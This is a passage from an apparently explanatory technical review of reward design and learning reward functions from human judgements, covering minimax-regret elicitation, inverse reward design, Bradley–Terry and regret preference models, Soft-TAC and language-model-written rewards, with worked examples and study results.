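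*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers three methods that train the language model directly on preferences, so the reward is implicit in the model. For two of them, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate, a measure of how often people or judges would prefer the model's answers. For the third, the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

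These results come from systems that write text, and the "true" reward in the experiments by Wen and Razin was itself a reward model, so the effects may differ in size for a car or a lander. But the results suggest which comparisons a practitioner should collect. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when measured on pairs of a high-ranking answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better. For the TAC, this suggests including plenty of good trajectories, because a sample dominated by crashes mostly tests distinctions between trajectories that a trained agent will no longer produce.

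It is less clear whether the sample should come from the agent itself. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from the language model they were optimising, it correlated with PPO results at 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 to 0.70 for the other models. All of these answers came from models before optimisation, so they could still leave out the kinds of answers the model would give after PPO.

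A practitioner can deal with that problem by returning to the stakeholder after training. If the new agent does something that no earlier clip showed, the practitioner adds it to the sample, asks for more comparisons and recalculates the score. The Gran Turismo system did this automatically after each round. With a human stakeholder, every round takes more of that person's time and another training run.

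## Inferring the reward from a stakeholder's judgements

A practitioner can use an algorithm to infer the reward from a stakeholder's judgements instead of tuning weights by hand. These may be yes-or-no answers, a rough first reward function, comparisons or ratings. Each method makes an assumption about how people produce these judgements, and if it is wrong, the algorithm can infer the wrong reward.

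### Asking only what the decision needs

People find it hard to put an exact number on an outcome, and the agent may not need one. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) start with a lower and upper bound for each reward value. They look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever the true values are, and ask only questions that could improve it.

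They judge a policy by its maximum regret. For any reward function within the bounds, the regret is the return that the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward function. The maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the reward functions still possible. The method picks the policy that makes this as small as possible, and the result is the minimax regret:

minimax regret = min over policies f, max over rewards r, of [best return under r − return of f under r]

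Suppose a taxi can take three routes, and a passenger has given only a rough range for the value of each.

| Route | Possible values | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5 to 6 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Coast road | 0 to 10 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Back streets | −20 to 3 | 10 − (−20) = 30 |

For now the taxi should take the motorway, which is at most 5 points worse than the best route. The next question is whether the coast road is worth at least 5. If the passenger says no, no route can be better than the motorway, so its maximum regret drops to 0 and the questions stop. If the passenger says yes, the taxi switches to the coast road, whose maximum regret is now 6 − 5 = 1.

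Asking about the back streets would be a waste, even though they have the widest range, because they can't beat the motorway at any value in that range. Regan and Boutilier's rule avoids such questions. It multiplies the width of each range by how often the agent would collect that reward under either the current policy or the rival policy that causes the largest regret. It then halves the range with the highest product. Neither policy here uses the back streets, so their product is 0.

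The passenger doesn't have to think in points either. If the worst imaginable trip is worth −20 and the best is worth 10, a gamble with a five-in-six chance of the best and a one-in-six chance of the worst is worth 5. The practitioner can ask whether the passenger prefers the coast road or that gamble.

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random tasks with 50 reward values each. The method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the total width of the ranges was 68% of the original. Always halving the widest range cut the total width to 16% of the original but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, sharing computing resources between two servers, the questions covered only 12% of the 900 reward values.

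A computer gave all the answers in these tests and never made a mistake. The method assumes that a person won't make mistakes either, since each answer permanently rules out part of a range. If the passenger values the coast road at 9 but wrongly says that it is worth less than 5, the taxi takes the motorway. The calculated maximum regret is then 0, but the real loss is 3 to 4 points. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. They also warn that people may call a state good because it leads to other good states, which would count the later reward twice. The Hungry Thirsty experts who rewarded quenched thirst may have done something similar.

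Stopping early also limits the answers to one decision. After the passenger's "no", every remaining reward function ranks the motorway first. But if the motorway closes, they don't all agree on whether the coast road or the back streets ranks higher. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes this as a general problem, because feedback usually fits a set of reward functions. Researchers typically either collect enough feedback to make the set very small or use the learned reward only for the purpose its method was designed for. More feedback is often unavailable, and restricting the use means the reward can't safely be transferred to a new environment.

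### A written reward as evidence

Practitioners usually do write a reward function, and it says something about what they want even when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about the intended reward. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

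β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and when β is large they nearly always write one that works. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give the probability of each candidate true reward, given the reward the designer wrote.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. Since the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that doesn't. The written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

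How the robot acts under this uncertainty depends on how it plans. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the route through the lava takes 5 steps and the route around it takes 11. Lava is equally likely to be harmless or to subtract 10 points.

| Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −5 | −15 | −10 | −15 |
| Round the lava | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 |

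A robot that maximises the average return still drives through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning, which favours a route around it. In their simulated grid world, the risk-averse robot avoided the lava, while a robot that optimised the reward as written drove into it. In another test, two sensors identified the same cells as targets during training but differed afterwards. The risk-averse robot went to a target that both sensors identified, while the other robot went to cells that only one sensor identified as targets.

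This approach protects against things the designer forgot because they never came up, but much less against a reward that already fails in the training environment. P25, one of the Hungry Thirsty participants, wrote a reward whose best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Inverse reward design would treat that policy as evidence of what P25 wanted. A lower β makes the algorithm give less weight to the designer's reward, but someone has to choose β.

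### One reward for each environment

Designers often test a reward in several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each. The algorithm treats every one of them as evidence about a single true reward θ and multiplies the probabilities:

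P(θ | all written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(reward 1 | θ, environment 1) × P(reward 2 | θ, environment 2) × …

Each environment only has to determine some of the reward weights. For a household robot arm, a room with a vase and a table shows how the designer trades off those two objects, and a room with a person shows how far the arm should stay from someone's head.

Ratner and colleagues recruited people online for two studies comparing this method with the usual one, in which a single reward has to work in every environment. Thirty people set weights for a grid world with five training environments. Another 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the participants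 hadn't seen. Participants also found it easier. In the grid world, they gave it an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for the usual method.

Some of the benefit could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This improved them, but they still led to significantly more regret than the combined separate rewards.

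Ratner and colleagues then varied the grid-world task with new groups of participants. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. It made little difference when each contained all five, because the designer still had to balance all of them at once, or when each contained only two, because the trade-offs were already easy. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although the method lowered regret overall.

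Participants could see the path the agent should take, so the studies tested whether people could find weights for behaviour someone else had chosen. The formula also assumes that a designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. A person who always scores moments separately will make related mistakes in every environment, and multiplying the probabilities would then make the algorithm too confident in the shared error.

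### Learning from comparisons

Most systems that learn a reward from people use comparisons between trajectories. They need a preference model, which is an assumption about how the person's underlying reward produces their choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It says that the chance of someone preferring trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ depends on the difference between their returns:

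P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))))

When two trajectories have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the chance for the higher-return trajectory to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88% and a difference of 5 to 99.3%. Using this model means assuming that people judge trajectories by their total reward and make more mistakes when the totals are similar. If someone prefers one drive to another nine times out of ten, that rate can also be used to infer how much better the preferred drive is.

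To learn the reward, the algorithm starts with some weights, calculates the probability of each choice that the person made, and adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

cross-entropy loss = −log P(the choice the person made).

A mistaken label can greatly affect this loss. Suppose the current reward gives a safe drive a return 5 points higher than a crash, but the stakeholder clicked on the crash by accident. The model assigns that click a probability of 0.7%, so the loss is about 5, compared with 0.007 for a click on the safe drive. The algorithm can reduce the total loss by raising the crash's return relative to the safe drive's.

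Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the ranking score from Muslimani and colleagues, limits the damage. Its loss for one pair is

Soft-TAC loss = 1 − y × tanh(α × (G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))),

where y is again 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if not. This loss never exceeds 2. The following table compares the two losses with α = 1. The gap is the return of the trajectory that the person chose minus the return of the other one, so a negative gap means that the reward contradicts the label. The pull is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair pushes the weights towards agreeing with its label.

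| Gap | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

With cross-entropy, a labelled pair changes the learned reward most when the reward strongly contradicts the label. With Soft-TAC, a pair has the most effect when its two returns are nearly equal, and almost none when the reward contradicts the label by a wide margin.

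Muslimani and colleagues show the consequences with five items whose features have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is a weight w times the feature, and higher values are better. Four comparisons of neighbouring items are labelled correctly, and a fifth, between items 2 and 4, is labelled incorrectly. With cross-entropy, w settles at about 0.53, where the wrong label pulls it down about four times as hard as each correct label pulls it up. With Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon stops mattering, and w reaches about 2.3 by the end of training.

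Both weights are positive, so both rewards put the five items in the right order. The size of w matters only when the reward has other terms, as it did in the Gran Turismo experiment on fast driving. Under cross-entropy, some pairs that contradicted the reward kept lowering the weight on progress, which is why it ended up so far below the weight from Soft-TAC.

A larger weight isn't necessarily more accurate, though. In the five-item example, the Soft-TAC loss keeps falling as w grows, so the final value of w depends on when training stops. Training with cross-entropy converges to a definite value, which gives information about the strength of the person's preferences if their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

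Soft-TAC also cannot distinguish a mistaken label from a correct one that the current reward contradicts. If a stakeholder correctly marks a rare drive as dangerous but the reward rates it highly, that pair may have as little influence as one labelled by an accidental click.

### How much error the losses can absorb

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α goes to infinity, wrong labels don't change which reward minimises the expected Soft-TAC loss, provided that each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabelled. In this limit, a pair adds 0 to the loss when the reward agrees with its label and 2 when it doesn't. If the person mislabels a pair 30% of the time, the pair's expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for a reward that ranks it correctly and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for one that ranks it wrongly.

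The chance of a mistake can differ from pair to pair, so the theorem allows for people who find close calls harder. But it doesn't cover systematic errors. If a stakeholder usually prefers the worse of two drives because its danger is hard to see in the clip, the wrong ranking has the lower loss. The proof also assumes that some reward in the chosen form fits all the correct labels. It concerns expected loss, so a small sample can still mislead. The experiments used α = 1, where the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

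In four simulated tasks, Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy on average, but the difference was significant in only one task under a one-sided test. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Reacher (a robot arm), final return | −23.3 ± 4.4 | −30.6 ± 5.9 | −3.5 ± 0.03 | 0.055 |
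| Hopper (a one-legged robot), final return | 1,011 ± 41 | 991 ± 56 | 2,540 ± 214 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo, lap time in seconds | 270.7 ± 0.7 | 277.7 ± 0.3 | 276.0 ± 0.2 | 0.003 |

The Gran Turismo labels came from recorded lap times, so they contained no human error. The troublesome pairs were those the reward couldn't match by changing its single free weight. The result shows that Soft-TAC can work when the reward is too simple to fit all the labels, but it doesn't test the method on a careless stakeholder's labels.

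People did supply the labels for two other driving styles in the game, by ranking videos of races from aggressive to timid. Agents trained for aggression with Soft-TAC went off the track significantly more often than those trained with cross-entropy (p = 0.002), but their overtaking and finishing positions were not significantly better. For the timid style, the differences between the two losses were all in the expected direction but not significant (p between 0.052 and 0.086).

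In Hopper and Reacher, changing the loss made far less difference than using either learned reward instead of the true one. In Hopper, agents trained on the learned rewards earned about 40% as much as agents trained on the true reward.

### Learning from ratings

A comparison shows which of two drives is better but not whether either is any good. Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" can show this, and each requires only one viewing. The Reacher labels in the table above began as ratings. Seven people each rated about 159 clips, and Muslimani and colleagues paired clips with different ratings to produce about 9,900 comparisons per person. These comparisons are far from independent, because one careless rating affects every pair that contains the clip.

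*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes an algorithm that learns a reward directly from the ratings. It draws one trajectory from each rating class and ranks them by their returns under the current reward. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the ranks so that it can calculate how to adjust the reward.

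The method only requires each "good" drive to have a higher return than any "neutral" drive, whereas an earlier rating method required all the "good" drives to have similar returns. The theory assumes that the person sorts trajectories into classes without error and keeps to the same boundaries. In practice, people often change their standards as they see more clips, so the method can add or merge classes during training. In a study with human raters, it outperformed the earlier method, although results varied substantially between participants. Participants reported a low workload.

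### Rewards written by language models

In LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso, 2025), language models write reward functions from a description of the task. They also devise the metrics for choosing the best one, without a human definition of success. This approach assumes that the person's description includes everything that matters, or that the model can guess the rest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well rewards written by a language model match a known true reward, using their simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Each task had two versions with different true rewards. The researchers asked Gemini 3 to write a reward from the task description alone or with one of two kinds of guidance. The guidance was either a statement of goals like those a careful stakeholder might write, or a very detailed description that a language model produced by reading the true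 reward's code. For the pandemic task, the detailed description included the exact trade-off that one more percentage point of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown.

Even the very detailed description often failed to make the reward more aligned. In the insulin task that put the patient's health first, the TAC was 0.16 with no guidance, 0.27 with the stakeholder-style statement and 0.21 with the detailed description, with standard errors between 0.17 and 0.29. Guidance helped more when the true reward was simple. When that reward was just the average speed of all vehicles, the detailed description raised the TAC from 0.67 to a perfect 1.

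The descriptions may be partly to blame. The insulin one gave the exchange rate between health risk and dose, but described the risk as a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving the formula. A stakeholder who describes a goal in words is likely to leave similar gaps.

### Comparisons of imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose using a language model to choose what to measure, then learning the weights from comparisons. Their method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), has two stages. In the first, one copy of the model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. The two copies discuss what people might care about, drop anything the agent's sensors can't measure, and write a short list of features as code. For the pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The copies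 also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach.

In the second stage, the algorithm makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. The stakeholder then judges which of two trajectories is better. For example, one might have fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. Nobody has to run the agent or a simulator, which matters when trying out bad policies would be slow or dangerous.

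One version of EARS assumes that the answers never contain mistakes. It keeps every set of weights that fits all the answers so far and selects the pair on which these weights disagree most for the next question. This resembles the way Regan and Boutilier narrow the ranges for a taxi passenger. But EARS has no information about what the agent can do in the environment, so it can't skip trade-offs that would never affect a decision. A single contradictory answer can also leave no weights that fit. The other version assumes Bradley–Terry noise and selects the pair on which ten learned models disagree most.

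The following scores measure how well the rewards matched the true ones when Gemini 3, given the very detailed description, either wrote the reward itself or answered the comparisons for EARS. Each score is an average over three runs, with its standard error.

| Task and true reward | TAC, model writes the reward | TAC, EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | Low | 0.32 ± 0.08 |
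| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.07 |
| Insulin, health first | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.00 |
| Insulin, cost and survival | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Driving, speed and safe distances | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.20 |
| Driving, speed alone | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |

EARS made the biggest difference for insulin, where it raised the score for the health-first reward from 0.27 to 0.85 with the stakeholder-style statement. Neither method closely matched the driving reward that included safe distances, and with the stakeholder-style statement, EARS did worse on that reward than writing it directly.

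The scores depend heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw sensor readings as features, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Many of those readings are unrelated to any goal, and the algorithm asked unhelpful questions about them.

Those insulin scores come from separate tests in which a formula based on the true reward answered 2,000 comparisons, with some random mistakes. EARS also scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.90 on the driving reward for speed alone. These scores are probably too high. The true reward can't score an imagined trajectory, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the true ranking of 500 real ones, then calculated the TAC on the same 500. This problem doesn't affect the scores from tests where Gemini 3 answered.

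No human stakeholder used EARS in these experiments. Language models played the stakeholder in the first stage, and the answers in the second came from a model or a formula. A person would need about five and a half hours to make 2,000 comparisons at ten seconds each, whereas the expert in the Lunar Lander study judged 148. The method also assumes that people can judge a trajectory from a few totals without watching it, and that a trajectory's value is a weighted sum of those totals. Some imagined trajectories are physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and no infections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason about these meaningfully, and suggest a study with domain experts.

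*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* doesn't assume that a person starts out with settled preferences. A language model talks with the user about examples of an agent's behaviour, and the user works out what they want as they criticise the examples. A second model then uses the conversation to score new trajectories on the user's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its scores were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

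## What a stakeholder's comparison expresses

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) and most reward-learning methods assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. This is plausible for a complete drive, but less so for a clip that stops halfway, because viewers also care about where the car ends up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and found that a different model predicted people's choices better.

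### Partial return and regret

A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, such as three moves from a longer drive. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in the segment. The standard partial-return model predicts which of two segments a person will prefer by putting the difference between their partial returns into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done. Let V*(s) be the highest return available from state s onwards. If nothing in the task is random,

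regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

An optimal segment has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. Under the regret model, people tend to prefer the segment with less regret, and the formula for their choices is otherwise the same as in the partial-return model.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts six moves away, so the best possible return is 50 − 6 = 44. Two clips each show three moves.

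| | Drives towards the destination | Drives away and picks up a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Moves still to go | 3 | 9 |
| Best return from there | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 | 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5 |

The partial-return model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the van that drives away, while the regret model gives a 99.3% chance that they prefer the other van. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, so every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0, and the partial-return model can't predict a preference between a brilliant move and a blunder.

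The two models agree if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task with no randomness. The starting values then cancel and no reward remains to be earned, so only the partial returns differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories partly for this reason. But a preference between two long trajectories gives the algorithm less information about which steps were good or bad.

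The models can disagree even about complete trajectories when outcomes depend on chance. In general, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. Suppose a car is stuck behind a tractor. Waiting gives a return of 9. Overtaking on a blind bend gives 10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, so its expected return is 4. A clip of a lucky overtaking has a higher partial return than a clip of waiting because it turned out well, but it also has a higher regret (9 − 4 = 5, compared with 0) because the decision to overtake was worse.

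### Which model predicts people's choices

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a van making deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the drive. A move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Some cells also held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants learned these values by driving the van themselves, so the researchers could calculate any segment's partial return and regret under a reward function the participants knew.

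Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, with the options "same" and "can't tell". After excluding people who had misunderstood the task and dropping the "can't tell" answers, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted the answers with the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
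|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The probabilities are calculated from the losses. The regret model did better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because the loss for a "same" answer can't be lower than it is for guessing. In a separate test on pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated with how much each segment had improved the van's position (Spearman correlations of about 0.3 or more), which the partial-return model can't explain.

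*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in four later control groups that received no guidance on how to choose. People in these groups preferred the segment with less regret in 56% to 73% of comparisons, and the segment with higher partial return in 49% to 60%. The two studies come from overlapping teams, and both use small grid worlds, so they don't show how large the difference would be for real driving.

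*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, offers some outside evidence against partial return. Five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how common these cases were.

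### Learning a reward with the wrong model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that when people answer by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns the optimal advantage instead of their reward function. The optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. An agent that maximises it still behaves optimally in the same environment, because only the best actions avoid a penalty. This may be why methods based on partial return often work well despite describing people poorly.

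However, the learned numbers depend on the environment. In the delivery example, a move away from the destination has an advantage of −2 and a move towards it has an advantage of 0. If the destination later changes, the learned reward will still send the van to the old one. The original reward of −1 per move and 50 on arrival would still work.

If people did answer by partial return, their answers could still leave out information the agent needs. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount w. Someone who judges outcomes without error always ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. This ranking is the same for w = 9 and w = 11, although the gamble is worth taking only when w = 11. Regret-based answers would distinguish the two cases, because they rank the better decision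 first whatever its outcome.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also doesn't change the difference in partial return between segments of equal length, although it can make an agent avoid its goal, as in the corridor example. This affected the delivery study, where rewards learned under the partial-return model from the original comparisons alone produced policies worse than choosing actions at random. The researchers collected a second set of comparisons to help that model. With the two sets combined, both models reliably produced near-optimal policies from about 180 comparisons or more. From 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often.

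### Beliefs about what happens next

A weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people know the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid with treasure to its right. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that they want something on the left.

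Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the partial return:

score = partial return + V(end)

V can be wrong. The algorithm learns both V and the reward function from the comparisons, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a belief about the route. The next table shows whether each assumption leads to a reward function that matches the person's goals, given unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that knows how the environment works.

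| How the person chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The greater flexibility requires much more data. In a simulation with 25 cells, the algorithm recovered the same reward from two simulated people with different beliefs. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons, roughly 100 times as many as the Lunar Lander expert made, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's estimate of the future then cancels out.

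People may also have beliefs about how capable the agent is. Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy that the person imagines the agent will follow. The person then judges an action to be good if it would work out well for that imagined agent.

Suppose one path runs along a cliff and takes 5 steps, while another stays away from the edge and takes 9. Each step costs 1 point and a fall costs 100. An agent that never falls scores −5 on the cliff path and −9 on the longer one, so the cliff path is better. If the agent would fall on one cliff trip in ten, the cliff path has an expected return of −5 − 10 = −15, and the longer path is better. A person who assumes the agent never falls will choose the cliff path, and training on that preference could teach an agent that does sometimes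 fall to take it.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in the learned policy's value is at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where δ measures the mismatch between the person's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times δ, since a small misjudgement can recur at every step. The theorem assumes idealised learning, so it is more useful for showing that better-matched beliefs reduce the possible loss than for predicting its size.

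To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, the researchers recruited 259 people for a study with driving videos. They led one group to expect a safe driver and another to expect an unsafe one, and gave a third group no cue. The analysis included 46 people per group. The preferences of the first two groups differed significantly (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick a random person from each of these two groups, the chance that the first scores higher differs by 31 percentage points from the chance that the second does. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The study therefore supports an effect of beliefs, but doesn't show how much people's ordinary assumptions about an agent distort their answers.

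Researchers have not settled on one model of what a comparison expresses. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model that falls between partial return and regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to text, proposing that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the alternatives could have achieved.

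### Changing how people answer

Instead of searching for a model that fits people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a model. They used the delivery task for most of their experiments and tested three approaches:

- **Showing the quantity.** Each clip came with its partial return or regret. This requires the true reward function, so it only tests whether people can be influenced.
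- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised with feedback. The researchers then asked which path had the higher "score so far" (partial return) or the higher "biggest possible final score" (equivalent to lower regret, because both clips started in the same place).
- **Rewording the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other versions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

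The table shows how often the target model, applied without any random error, predicted people's answers.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | With intervention | Significant increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
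| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

Partial return gained more than regret from every intervention, but it started lower. For the new task, participants learned the method with the van and then judged a spaceship with different rewards. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate regret, which may explain why the training had no effect. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

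Rewording had little effect when outcomes were random. In a version of the delivery task with tunnels that led to random exits, the question about decision-making lowered the regret model's accuracy from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to elicit answers that fit a model based on the change in expected return, which includes good and bad luck. That model's accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. By a different measure, the question significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, which the researchers had not intended.

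The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The significance tests treated their several hundred answers as independent, although answers from one person are likely to be related. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing checks of understanding and attention, including 33 of 60 in the main rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the task, but the uneven exclusions make the groups harder to compare.

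Answers that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards. An exception was partial-return training on the delivery task, after which the learned rewards performed poorly even though the answers fitted the model much better. The sample had too few pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, so it provided little information about the constant added to each step. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. Regret training led to better rewards on the new task even though it hadn't made the answers fit the model any better.

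### A low score for a correct reward

These experiments also show how low a correct reward function can score on the TAC. The researchers had taught participants the true reward function. In the control groups, ranking the clips by partial return under that function matched 49% to 60% of participants' answers, which corresponds to a TAC between about −0.03 and 0.20 if there are no ties. Among participants who saw the partial returns or learned to calculate them, agreement was 75% to 86%, for a TAC of about 0.51 to 0.73.

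This conversion is rough, because short clips often have equal returns and the TAC has its own rule for ties. Three-move clips are also an extreme case, since they leave out nearly all of the task. But a practitioner who saw a score of 0.1 would probably start changing the reward, even though the score was low because it counted only the reward earned during the clip, while the stakeholder had judged where the van was heading.

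The TAC can score a wrong reward function above the true one. If a stakeholder answers purely by regret, a reward function equal to the optimal advantage matches every answer and scores 1, while the true reward scores lower if partial return and regret rank any of the pairs differently. Tuning the true reward to raise its score would then make it reward following the current route.

A practitioner can avoid much of this by showing complete trajectories that start in the same state, or clips that start and end in the same states. If luck matters, the stakeholder can compare gambles instead of single outcomes, which Muslimani and colleagues allow for in the TAC. In the tractor example, the stakeholder would compare waiting with overtaking at a one-in-ten risk of a crash, rather than with a clip of overtaking that happened to succeed. Ranking clips by regret would also match stakeholders' answers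 better, but it requires finding the best behaviour under each candidate reward.

### Does training distort the stakeholder's views?

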